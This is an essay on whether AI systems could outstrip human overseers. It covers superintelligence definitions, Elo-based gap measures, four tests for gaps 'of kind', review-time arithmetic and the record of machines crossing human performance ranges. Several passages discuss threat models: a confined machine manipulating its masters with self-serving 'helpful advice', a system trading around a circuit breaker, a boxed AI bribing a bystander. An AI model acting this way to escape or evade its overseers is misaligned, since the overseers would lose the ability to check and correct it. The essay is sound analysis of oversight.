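# Capability gaps between AI systems and people, and what they imply for oversight

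## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A hospital board can usually oversee surgeons effectively, although few of its members could perform an operation. The board compares surgeons' death and complication rates, pays a surgeon from another hospital to review doubtful cases, and can take away a surgeon's right to operate. Board members don't need surgical skill to do this, but they do need patients who visibly recover or fail to, outside surgeons who can follow what their colleague did, and a surgeon who treats one patient at a time and cannot work without an operating theatre.

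Many people who work on AI safety think the arrangements laymen use to oversee experts would not work for an AI system that far outperforms everyone in most fields at once.

*Capability* is how well a person or system performs a class of tasks, measured by results. A *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the party that oversees and the party it oversees. The gap depends on the class of tasks, so a surgeon can be far more capable than the hospital's accountant at surgery but far less capable at accounting. *Oversight* means observing what an agent does, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop it. The *overseer* is whoever does this, which may be a person, an institution or another AI system. An overseer may be able to do only some of these things. For example, a board member might watch a whole operation on video without understanding it, or understand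 what went wrong an hour too late to intervene. *Verification* is checking that an answer is right, as opposed to finding it.

*Superintelligence* is the extreme case. In his book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines it as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is good only at chess. For a system that far outperforms the best people in only one field, Bostrom adds the field's name, as in "engineering superintelligence".

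Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that a single brain beats them at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. By 2014 he had broadened his definition to include a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller minds. The difference matters for oversight because oversight is rarely done by one person. A system could outperform every individual auditor and still miss things that an audit firm would find in three months, and neither definition settles whether the system should be compared with individuals or with organizations.

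### The argument in four steps

The case for treating such a system differently runs as follows.

1. People differ in capability, but within a limited range.
2. AI systems could go far beyond that range, and in many domains at once.
3. The safeguards that people use on one another rely on features of the human range.
4. Those safeguards may therefore fail against a system beyond it.

The claim that people differ within a limited range (step 1) removes a possible precedent for managing large capability gaps. Institutions already manage the gap between novices and world experts, and if that gap is enormous, their record is a reason for confidence. If it is small, as step 1 implies, their record covers only small gaps. The clearest measurements come from games, where ratings put beginners, champions and machines on one scale, but most of the work that people want to oversee has no such scale.

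Step 2 makes a claim about height and another about breadth. On height, Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, points out that no natural law makes human intelligence the upper limit. This establishes that there is room above the human range, but not how much. Game-playing machines and the physical differences between computers and brains, such as speed and ease of copying, also bear on the question. Breadth needs separate evidence. Chess programs have been better than every human player for years, but their advantage is confined to chess, and they have not required new institutions to restrain them.

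Safeguards may differ in whether they rely on features of the human range (step 3). A second opinion works only if somebody roughly equal to the expert is available to give it. A rule that two people must sign for a payment depends on how hard it is for two people to conspire. A bank's spending limit depends on neither, and may hold against a very clever customer as well as a dull one. The evidence has to come from examining courts, boards and regulators one safeguard at a time.

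The conclusion, that these safeguards may fail (step 4), is modest. Two bodies of work bear on how far to strengthen it: results in computer science about when a weak checker can verify a strong prover's answers, and experiments in which people or small models supervise stronger systems. An obvious reply to the claim is that a weaker party can prepare. Bostrom's book gives the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs passed futures contracts on the US stock market back and forth and drove prices down, until at 2:45 p.m. an automatic circuit breaker halted trading in those contracts. Trading resumed five seconds later and prices soon began to recover. Events moved too fast for human supervisors, but the safeguard worked because people had foreseen that kind of trouble and set the breaker in advance. Bostrom notes that the programs were not particularly intelligent.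 The crash is decent evidence that prepared safeguards can cope with speed, but it doesn't show whether they would stop a system that could work out what triggers the breaker and trade around it.

The argument is about whether people would notice and be able to act if something went wrong with an AI system. Its four steps don't imply that a system would do anything harmful. Similarly, most surgeons are honest, and the board is there for the exceptions and honest mistakes. Why an AI system might have harmful aims is a separate question, which Bostrom also sets aside when he describes how one could seize power.

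### Putting a number on a gap

Chess players have an exact way to state a capability gap. The Elo rating gives each player a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how they will share the points when they meet:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's lead in rating points, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For equally rated players, D is zero and each expects half the points. A player who is 400 points behind expects 1/(1 + 10) of the points, or about 9 per cent. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The curve is smooth and never quite reaches zero, so the formula by itself gives no threshold at which a large gap becomes a different kind of gap.

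Bostrom advises against using a rating like this for intelligence in general. If somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because researchers know how they correlate with success at school and at work, but the AI might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that do little except solve test questions. He prefers to ask whether a system excels at specific, strategically important tasks: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and economically productive work.

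The number has another shortcoming for oversight, because an overseer does not have to win. The 9 per cent is the share of points the weaker player takes when both play the same game under the same rules. A hospital board member who is far worse at surgery than the surgeon may still notice, nine times in ten, that the surgeon's patients are dying too often. How well a weak overseer does depends on how much easier checking is than doing, which player ratings don't measure.

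### Where the idea came from

The worry goes back at least to the early days of the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas and arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The timeline also includes the statistician I. J. Good's 1959 description of what he later named the intelligence explosion.

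Good's best-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The oversight problem lies in that condition, because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

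In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Good's passage and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Eric Drexler had proposed restricting superhuman systems with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against confinement by comparing the machine to a person locked in their house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also set them free. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

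The locked house example assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters act on advice they have not understood. Masters who acted only on what they could verify would be harder to fool but would get less help. Vinge called faster thinking alone "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight, and he held that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in some similar way, though he admitted that it was hard to say how. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

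Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the animal analogy with Vinge on an email list for futurists. Hal Finney called the analogy attractive and asked whether people could understand posthumans at all.

Most people now meet this comparison in the form given to it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two lines he would draw in his lectures. The first has "village idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky says a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. He places them almost side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he argues that only minor adjustments set Einstein's brain apart,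 while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong: Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about planet-sized artificial brains at the age of twelve, though he concedes that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. But culture doesn't fully account for Hofstadter's objection, because Yudkowsky's line measures distance between brain designs, and a small difference in design can make a very large difference in results. By Yudkowsky's own account, Einstein's brain was nearly the same as anyone else's, yet few other people could have produced general relativity. If capability means results, showing that the human range is narrow requires measurements of performance rather than anatomy, and those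 measurements may differ between chess and physics.

Bostrom reprinted the scale in 2014 and concluded from it that building a machine with the general intelligence of the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. This would be bad for oversight, because people could check the work directly only during the short period when people and machines were close in ability. He also suggested that the gap between a superintelligent AI and us might be less like the gap between a genius and the average person than like the gap between the average person and a beetle or a worm.

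All of these comparisons leave out that people build AI systems, choose what to train them on, and test them before release. Beetles and chimpanzees had no such control over humans. This control helps the overseers, but how much depends on whether they can interpret the test results correctly, so it does not refute the argument.

### AI systems in late 2026

As of October 2026, no AI system meets Bostrom's definition. The strongest systems outperform human experts on some measures, first in chess and more recently on a growing number of written tests. They do worse than experts on others, particularly open-ended work that lasts weeks. This progress is hard to place on a single line from mouse to Einstein, because the same system's position depends on the task.

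A separate question is whether people can still oversee these systems by reading what they do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the difficulty as one of getting ground truth about a model's behavior. When a person can read the record of a model's actions and tell whether something is wrong, developers can find a fault, fix it and check again. This process breaks down when a system is smarter than its overseer, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. According to the essay, this had not yet happened with the models of late 2025. Some records were so long that reviewers found another model's help useful, but a person could still understand everything in them. This is the opinion of one well-placed insider at a company that sells such models, and the models have become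 considerably more capable in the almost one year since.

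## What would make a gap one of kind rather than degree

Reviewers who need a model's help to get through a very long record are short of time. With a few more weeks or colleagues, they could read it all themselves. But if a reviewer had read every line and still couldn't tell what the system was doing, more time and colleagues might not help. People who call superintelligence "different in kind" usually have this second problem in mind.

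A *gap of kind* is one that the weaker side cannot close with any practical amount of *compensation*, meaning offsetting advantages such as time, numbers, a head start or tools. Every other gap is one of degree, however large. Elo ratings don't show where a gap of degree becomes one of kind, so we have to draw the distinction by what the weaker side can and cannot do. Writers on the subject have at least four inabilities in mind, and a gap can involve only some of them.

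### Four tests

The *time test* is the most demanding. A gap meets it if the weaker side cannot understand a result however long it takes. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Presumably it still couldn't if it lived for a thousand years.

A gap meets the *help test* if neither more people nor better tools would close it. A thousand people who read no Hungarian understand a Hungarian contract no better than one of them does, but one person with a dictionary and a few years of lessons can read it. Tools and time close this gap even though adding people does not, so it is one of degree.

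A gap meets the *checking test* if the weaker side cannot check a result even after someone has explained it. *Strong uncontainability*, an article about agents whose strategies people could not recognise as good, gives an example that comes close to meeting this test. A person from the 10th century wants a cooler house. They understand the problem and can think of solutions, such as diverting a stream through the living room. But if a visitor gave them the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because they know nothing about how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a motor.

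The air conditioner falls just short of the test, because the visitor can explain the missing physics and some experiments with pumps would confirm part of it. The householder could also switch the machine on and feel the air, but that would not reveal harm that comes later or somewhere else. Manufacturers missed such harm too. They used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants for about four decades before chemists worked out, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

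A gap meets the *foresight test* if the weaker side cannot foresee what the stronger side will do next, even if it can foresee who will win. The idea comes from Vernor Vinge's difficulty writing a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected an attempt with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

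Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew that it would try to win and would usually succeed. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, in which a person grows less sure of the moves and more sure of the result.

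The article illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human player writes down how likely each legal move is. A player with no idea, facing 20 legal moves, can write 5 per cent beside each one. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the player's percentages as the odds. The player is exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked very unlikely, the player should conclude that it has found a strong move and that the game is going worse than expected. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. A player with unlimited computing power could work out the result from the moves, but a real player's beliefs about the result contain information that the percentages lack.

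Of the four tests, unpredictability is the least informative about whether oversight is possible. A hospital board oversees surgeons without being able to predict their next cut. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, people who write a superhuman chess program give up predicting its exact moves "without machine aid". With that aid, they could often learn a move in advance by running a second copy of the program. Unpredictability also doesn't show that a system is more capable than people, since a less competent system can surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to think about (Yudkowsky 2015, *Cognitive uncontainability*).

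How well people can foresee a system's actions also depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this limit holds only while the player is confined to the game. A machine that could turn its own circuits into a radio might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

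Knowing who will win helps an overseer only if the overseer knows what the other side counts as winning. Deep Blue's programmers knew this because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Arbital contrasts this with finding a giant alien machine, where people could tell from the metal pipes and superconducting cables that somebody very capable had built it, but not what it was for. An overseer who doubts a system's aims is closer to the second case, and can be fairly sure that the system will achieve its goal without knowing what that goal is.

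### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, describes the three forms that he says a superintelligence could take. A *speed superintelligence* does what a person does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, although it need not be faster at the tasks they can do. A mind can have speed without quality, as in Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast.

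Bostrom does not apply the four tests himself, but his definitions imply answers to most of them.

| Does the gap meet the test? | Speed | Collective | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time test | No | No, though perhaps nobody could hold the whole result in mind | Yes |
| Help test | Only where the work doesn't divide among people | Only if people cannot organise themselves as well | Yes |
| Checking test | No, if the overseer can wait | No, if checkers can share out the parts | Sometimes, since some answers are easy to check |
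| Foresight test | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes |

The last column is less informative than it looks, because Bostrom defines quality superintelligence by what people cannot do, so it meets the time and help tests almost by definition. The definition doesn't show that anyone could build one. He supports the idea by analogy with the differences between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it.

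The middle column depends on how well people's abilities combine. The reading group's guide notes that a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner. In the discussion below the guide, the commenter PhilGoetz claims, based on counting the advances in four lists, that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blames bad organisation, while others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His count fits both explanations, and reviewing work is a different task from making a discovery. Still, the count gives some reason to doubt that a hundred times as many reviewers would understand a hundred times as much.

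Bostrom also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different things. If he is right, a gap of degree could become one of kind. For example, people might be able to follow a fast system's reasoning if given enough time, but that system might meanwhile design another whose reasoning they could not follow at all.

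### The case that no gap is one of kind

In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. He argued that machines of this kind can carry out any calculation a human clerk could do by rote. Today's AI systems run on digital computers, and everything a digital computer does breaks down into steps like these. A person with the rules, a pencil, and enough paper and time could therefore follow any computation these systems perform. On this view, people differ from the machine only in being slower and having less memory.

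A person can follow every step without understanding the result. *Strong uncontainability* counts this as understanding only in a "trivial" sense. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the physicist's views, imagines teaching his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child could do every operation correctly without knowing why, and might not notice if he forgot a rule. An overseer in that position could reproduce a system's plan line by line without being able to tell whether it was acceptable.

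In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch bases his claim on the ability to explain rather than on rote calculation. He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood, and he answers Rees's chimpanzee comparison with a dilemma. If people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. To say that people lack something no equipment could supply is, he argues, to claim that the world is not explicable, which he gives no better standing than the myth of Persephone. He guesses that any real AI would also be a universal explainer, and so a person in the relevant sense. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he responds to the suggestion that such machines might be to us as we are to ants by saying that part of the difference is only hardware, which people could also use to speed up their own thinking.

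The weak point is the second half of the dilemma. Rees needs only a world that people cannot fully explain, but Deutsch treats this as a world that nobody could explain. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet it isn't supernatural. Deutsch can answer that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, and that there is no further threshold. He is cautious about a related claim, though. He says it is conceivable that AI and universal explanation are different levels of universality, and he only "tentatively" assumes they are not. The commenters note that it is awkward to test whether a further threshold exists, since people cannot list the concepts they are unable to form. At most, they would notice that something worked and that nobody could say why. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* concludes that it is, but that judgment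 doesn't identify a limit on what people can explain.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally cannot understand it. He wants the overseeing system, A, to be better informed than the computation it oversees, C. Roughly, A *dominates* C if an outside judge who learned A's and C's estimates of any quantity would expect A's to be right on average and would gain nothing by adjusting it towards C's.

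His hard case is a program that searches through thousands of simple rules for labelling photographs and keeps the one that has worked best so far. Nobody reasoned their way to this rule, but its record is a good reason to trust it. An overseer who ignored the rule because it came with no explanation would lack information that the program uses. To dominate the program, the overseer has to work out everything the rule implies about the photographs.

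Christiano concedes that no fixed overseer can do this for every computation, because some computations have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. He asks instead for a method that produces a stronger overseer for each stronger system, using only slightly more resources than the system itself. If such a method exists, the help test never shows a gap of kind. He was optimistic enough to pursue the idea, but thought none of the practical versions he listed would work without some further mechanism.

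### What happens when there is a deadline

Suppose a person needs 1,000 times as long to follow a system's reasoning as the system took to produce it (a made-up factor, for illustration). One day of reasoning would then take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to follow. A patient overseer would eventually follow it all, so the gap fails the time test and counts as one of degree.

More reviewers shorten the wait only as far as the work divides among them. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* reviewers split the rest equally, then

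review time = 1,000 days × (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose one reviewer needs 1,000 days to check what an AI system produces in a day. If a tenth of that work is sequential, a hundred reviewers need about 109 days, and a million still need 100. Even unlimited reviewers could finish within a day only if no more than a thousandth of the work were sequential. If each step of the reasoning depends on the one before, the work can't be divided at all. A thousand reviewers could still keep pace with a system that worked every day by each taking a different day's output, but every verdict would arrive about 2.7 years late.

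Whether 2.7 years is too long depends on what the overseer is deciding. A regulator reviewing a new drug can withhold approval until the review is finished, though patients go without the drug in the meantime. An engineer defending a power grid against an attack may have ten minutes. Even if the two faced equally capable systems, the gap would be one of degree for the regulator and, for practical purposes, one of kind for the engineer. An overseer is therefore in a much stronger position if they can make the system wait.

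Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who doubts that superhuman AI is coming at all, points out in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that the theory that all computers are equivalent assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Kelly is answering people who expect to reproduce human thought in silicon, but his objection applies equally to the argument that a clerk with a pencil could carry out any computation. Deutsch's suggestion that people could speed up their own thinking would help if the equipment existed when they needed it and they knew it was not misleading them. For anything more complicated than a calculator, knowing that may be nearly as hard as the original problem.

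### Closed minds and the chimpanzee

The philosopher Colin McGinn stated the opposite view precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and people may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. McGinn saw nothing in the nature of reality to guarantee that people can grasp all of it, and he suggested that we cannot grasp the link between brain and consciousness. If he is right about closure, Deutsch is wrong about universal explainers. It would not follow that AI systems could grasp what people cannot, because a machine that people design and train on human writing might have the same limits.

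The gap between chimpanzees and people is the best evidence that gaps of kind exist, because it seems to meet every test. No chimpanzee has understood how an air conditioner works, and a thousand chimpanzees with a library wouldn't understand it either.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that much of the human lead comes from accumulated culture rather than differences between brains. By culture he means the techniques that people copy from one another and improve over generations. He discusses an experiment in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at copying a solution that someone had shown them. He also describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in a region where Aboriginal people had long lived.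 Their brains were as good as those of the local people, and they ate the same plant, a fern called nardoo, but they did not know the full procedure that makes it safe.

If the lead is mostly culture, a comparable lead for an AI system would consist largely of knowledge, which people can acquire. The 10th and 20th centuries differ in this way. *Strong uncontainability* stresses that people in both centuries were biologically the same, and takes this as a warning against assuming that our generation is the first to have the true laws of the universe. But the same fact is grounds for hope, because a child from the 10th century who grew up in the 20th could have become a refrigeration engineer. About twenty years of schooling would close the gap, so it is one of degree for anyone who has that much time.

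Culture doesn't fully explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, but the chimpanzees took up very little human culture. The ability to absorb and pass on culture is itself a difference between the species, and perhaps a small difference in the brain with enormous results. Deutsch would say this was the jump to universality and that it happens once. Someone who shares McGinn's outlook would ask why it should happen only once, and one example can't settle the matter.

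A limit could also exist in some subjects but not others. *Strong uncontainability* contrasts chemistry with human psychology. Chemists know the rules of their subject precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have found for exploiting it were often surprising. An overseer therefore has better grounds for ruling out outcomes when a system designs an industrial solvent than when it talks to the staff.

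### Whether there is a scale at all

Kelly rejects the single scale of intelligence that talk of gaps may seem to assume, with chimpanzees, people and machines at successive points. If intelligence were a single quantity, he writes, zoologists could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and they can't. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

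Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, state the objection more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them. One choice of weights might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as reasonable, would give a very different figure. They predict that AI will be a *strange intelligence*, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with errors that few people would make. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines and brains differ in design, so they think a very uneven system is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything.

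In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not a single number and that progress may run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and there is still a "clear and qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees.

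The reply is enough to answer Kelly. A system that does better than a person on every task in a list comes out ahead under any positive weights, so people need to agree on the weights only when each side is better at something. Even then, an advantage at one task may bring no control over outcomes. A squirrel's memory for acorns, for example, gives it no control over what happens to the forest. Kelly's own catalogue of possible minds includes one "whose logic is not understandable to us", so rejecting a single ladder of intelligence doesn't rule out a gap of kind. Each of the four tests applies to one class of tasks at a time and needs no overall score.

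The chimpanzee comparison is a weaker answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who doubt that one AI system will be ahead on nearly all the tasks being compared. It shows that one species can far outperform another even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, but not that AI development will produce such a gap. If their "strange intelligence" view is right, there will still be some tasks on which overseers can detect a strong system's failures.

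Overseers will also find it harder to guess where a strange intelligence will fail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too slight for a person to see can make a classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to human optical illusions and reject critics' claim that they prove the programs understand nothing. They cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the picture that people cannot detect. People's skills come in familiar combinations, and overseers constantly rely on this. A hospital board assumes that someone who can transplant a heart can also count the swabs afterwards, but it would have to check whether a strange intelligence had counted them correctly.

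## How wide the human range is, and how far machines have passed it in games

Human institutions are a useful precedent for overseeing AI only if the capability gaps they have managed were large. Yudkowsky's drawing puts the village idiot almost next to Einstein on a scale of intelligence, which implies that those gaps were small, because the two men have brains of nearly the same design.

A related argument is based on evolutionary time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) finds no sign in the fossil record that each improvement to our ancestors' brains took longer to evolve than the last. He puts about five million years between modern people and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a much smaller brain. Our species has existed for only a few hundred thousand years. If ability rose at a fairly steady rate throughout, little of the rise can have happened within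 our species, and the differences among living people should be small compared with the total rise.

Bostrom concluded from the drawing that AI would cross the human range quickly. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with hypothetical dates. An AI that matched a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander found the argument convincing until he saw how slowly machines had crossed the human range in practice.

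### The case that people differ widely

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, compares people's results instead of their brains. It cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

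Laboratories and mathematics contests attract people who are already good at the subject, so these comparisons probably understate how much people in general differ. They are less informative about the bottom of the scale, because the weakest Putnam entrants score zero, as a mouse would, and their scores can't show whether they are closer in ability to the mouse or to the winner.

A tenfold difference in output can come from much smaller differences in ability. Shockley suggested that publishing research takes several separate skills, from spotting a good problem to finishing the write-up, and that their effects multiply. Somebody who is 50 per cent better at each of eight such skills would produce about 25.6 times as much (1.5⁸). So people could be close together in every skill, as Yudkowsky's drawing suggests, but far apart in results. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how common such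 large differences are, or how much of them comes from training rather than talent.

Katja Grace, who wrote several of the group's studies, thinks that similar brains are poor evidence about AI in any case. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she argues that clever people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour might be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. In people, harmful mutations would correspond to the broken fuel tanks. New mutations appear in every generation and selection takes time to remove them, so people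 would differ in ability even if a better brain were very hard to design.

If Grace is right, we have no reason to expect AI to cross the human range in a day, even if all human brains are nearly identical. Her argument matters less to overseers, because they have to deal with the results whatever the cause.

Alexander likes the explanation from mutations but thinks it is incomplete, because the step from a mouse to an average person still looks far larger than the step from an average person to Einstein. He considers the idea that brains are badly suited to games like chess. He compares the brain to a powerful computer that has been locked to run only Minecraft, so that a user who needs a calculator has to build an extremely slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Bad chess players may be using their brains about as inefficiently. But this would not explain driving, which relies on abilities that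 brains did evolve for. When Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considers whether machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, a pattern like the strange intelligence Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict. He accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that machines' average performance would fall within the human range so often.

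He says the explanation that fits all the data is that people are so far above other animals that the differences among people are large too. On a made-up scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. His evidence is thin. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he thinks this range is about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. But *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives a correlation of only about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence among people.

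On Alexander's scale, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee and kept up the same pace would need several more decades to reach Einstein, which would give overseers time to adapt. Less reassuringly, he adds that intelligence must be easy to scale up if evolution raised it so far so quickly. By analogy, a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent, but its inventors can make a bigger one by adding more hydrogen. The human range could therefore be wide and still have an enormous amount of room above it, and AI Impacts' case does not address how much.

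### How long machines took to cross the range

One way to measure the human range without comparing brains is to time how long machines take to cross it on a given task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when programmers completed the first full chess program, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a higher rating than any person had. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, does the same for Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers the labelling of photographs. A more recent case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

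| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 42 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Best player in the world, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
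| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 3 per cent, May 2025 | Above the human average of 60 per cent, February 2026 | 9 months |

The shorter times are for narrower ranges of skill. In chess and Go, the upper mark is the best player among millions who compete. For labelling photographs, AI Impacts took its lower mark from five untrained people, whose median score was 81 per cent with five guesses per photograph. The upper mark is the better of two trained annotators, who was right about 95 per cent of the time. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so the best human labeller might do much better. On ARC-AGI-2, the upper mark is only the average person's score.

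Some of the early dates are also uncertain. The claim that a program played like a human beginner in 1957 rests on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so estimates of their strength are informed guesses.

Years are also a poor measure of the range's width unless machines improve at a constant rate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* points out that each doubling of the computing power behind an unchanged chess program adds only a fixed number of rating points, so going from beginner to champion takes many doublings. Better methods helped too. Deep Rybka 3.0 was far ahead of Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, about a quarter of what Deep Blue had used. Developers of recent AI systems have increased their computing power much faster than chess programmers could, so a nine-month crossing might mean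 that the range is narrow or that the machines were improving very fast. The difference hardly matters to an overseer, because nine months is short compared with the years institutions take to change their rules.

The choice of tasks may also exaggerate how slow crossings usually are. Commenting on Alexander's review, alexsloat observes that people stage contests against machines only where both sides have a chance of winning, and so not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets. The table omits arithmetic, at which electronic computers were far faster than people from the start.

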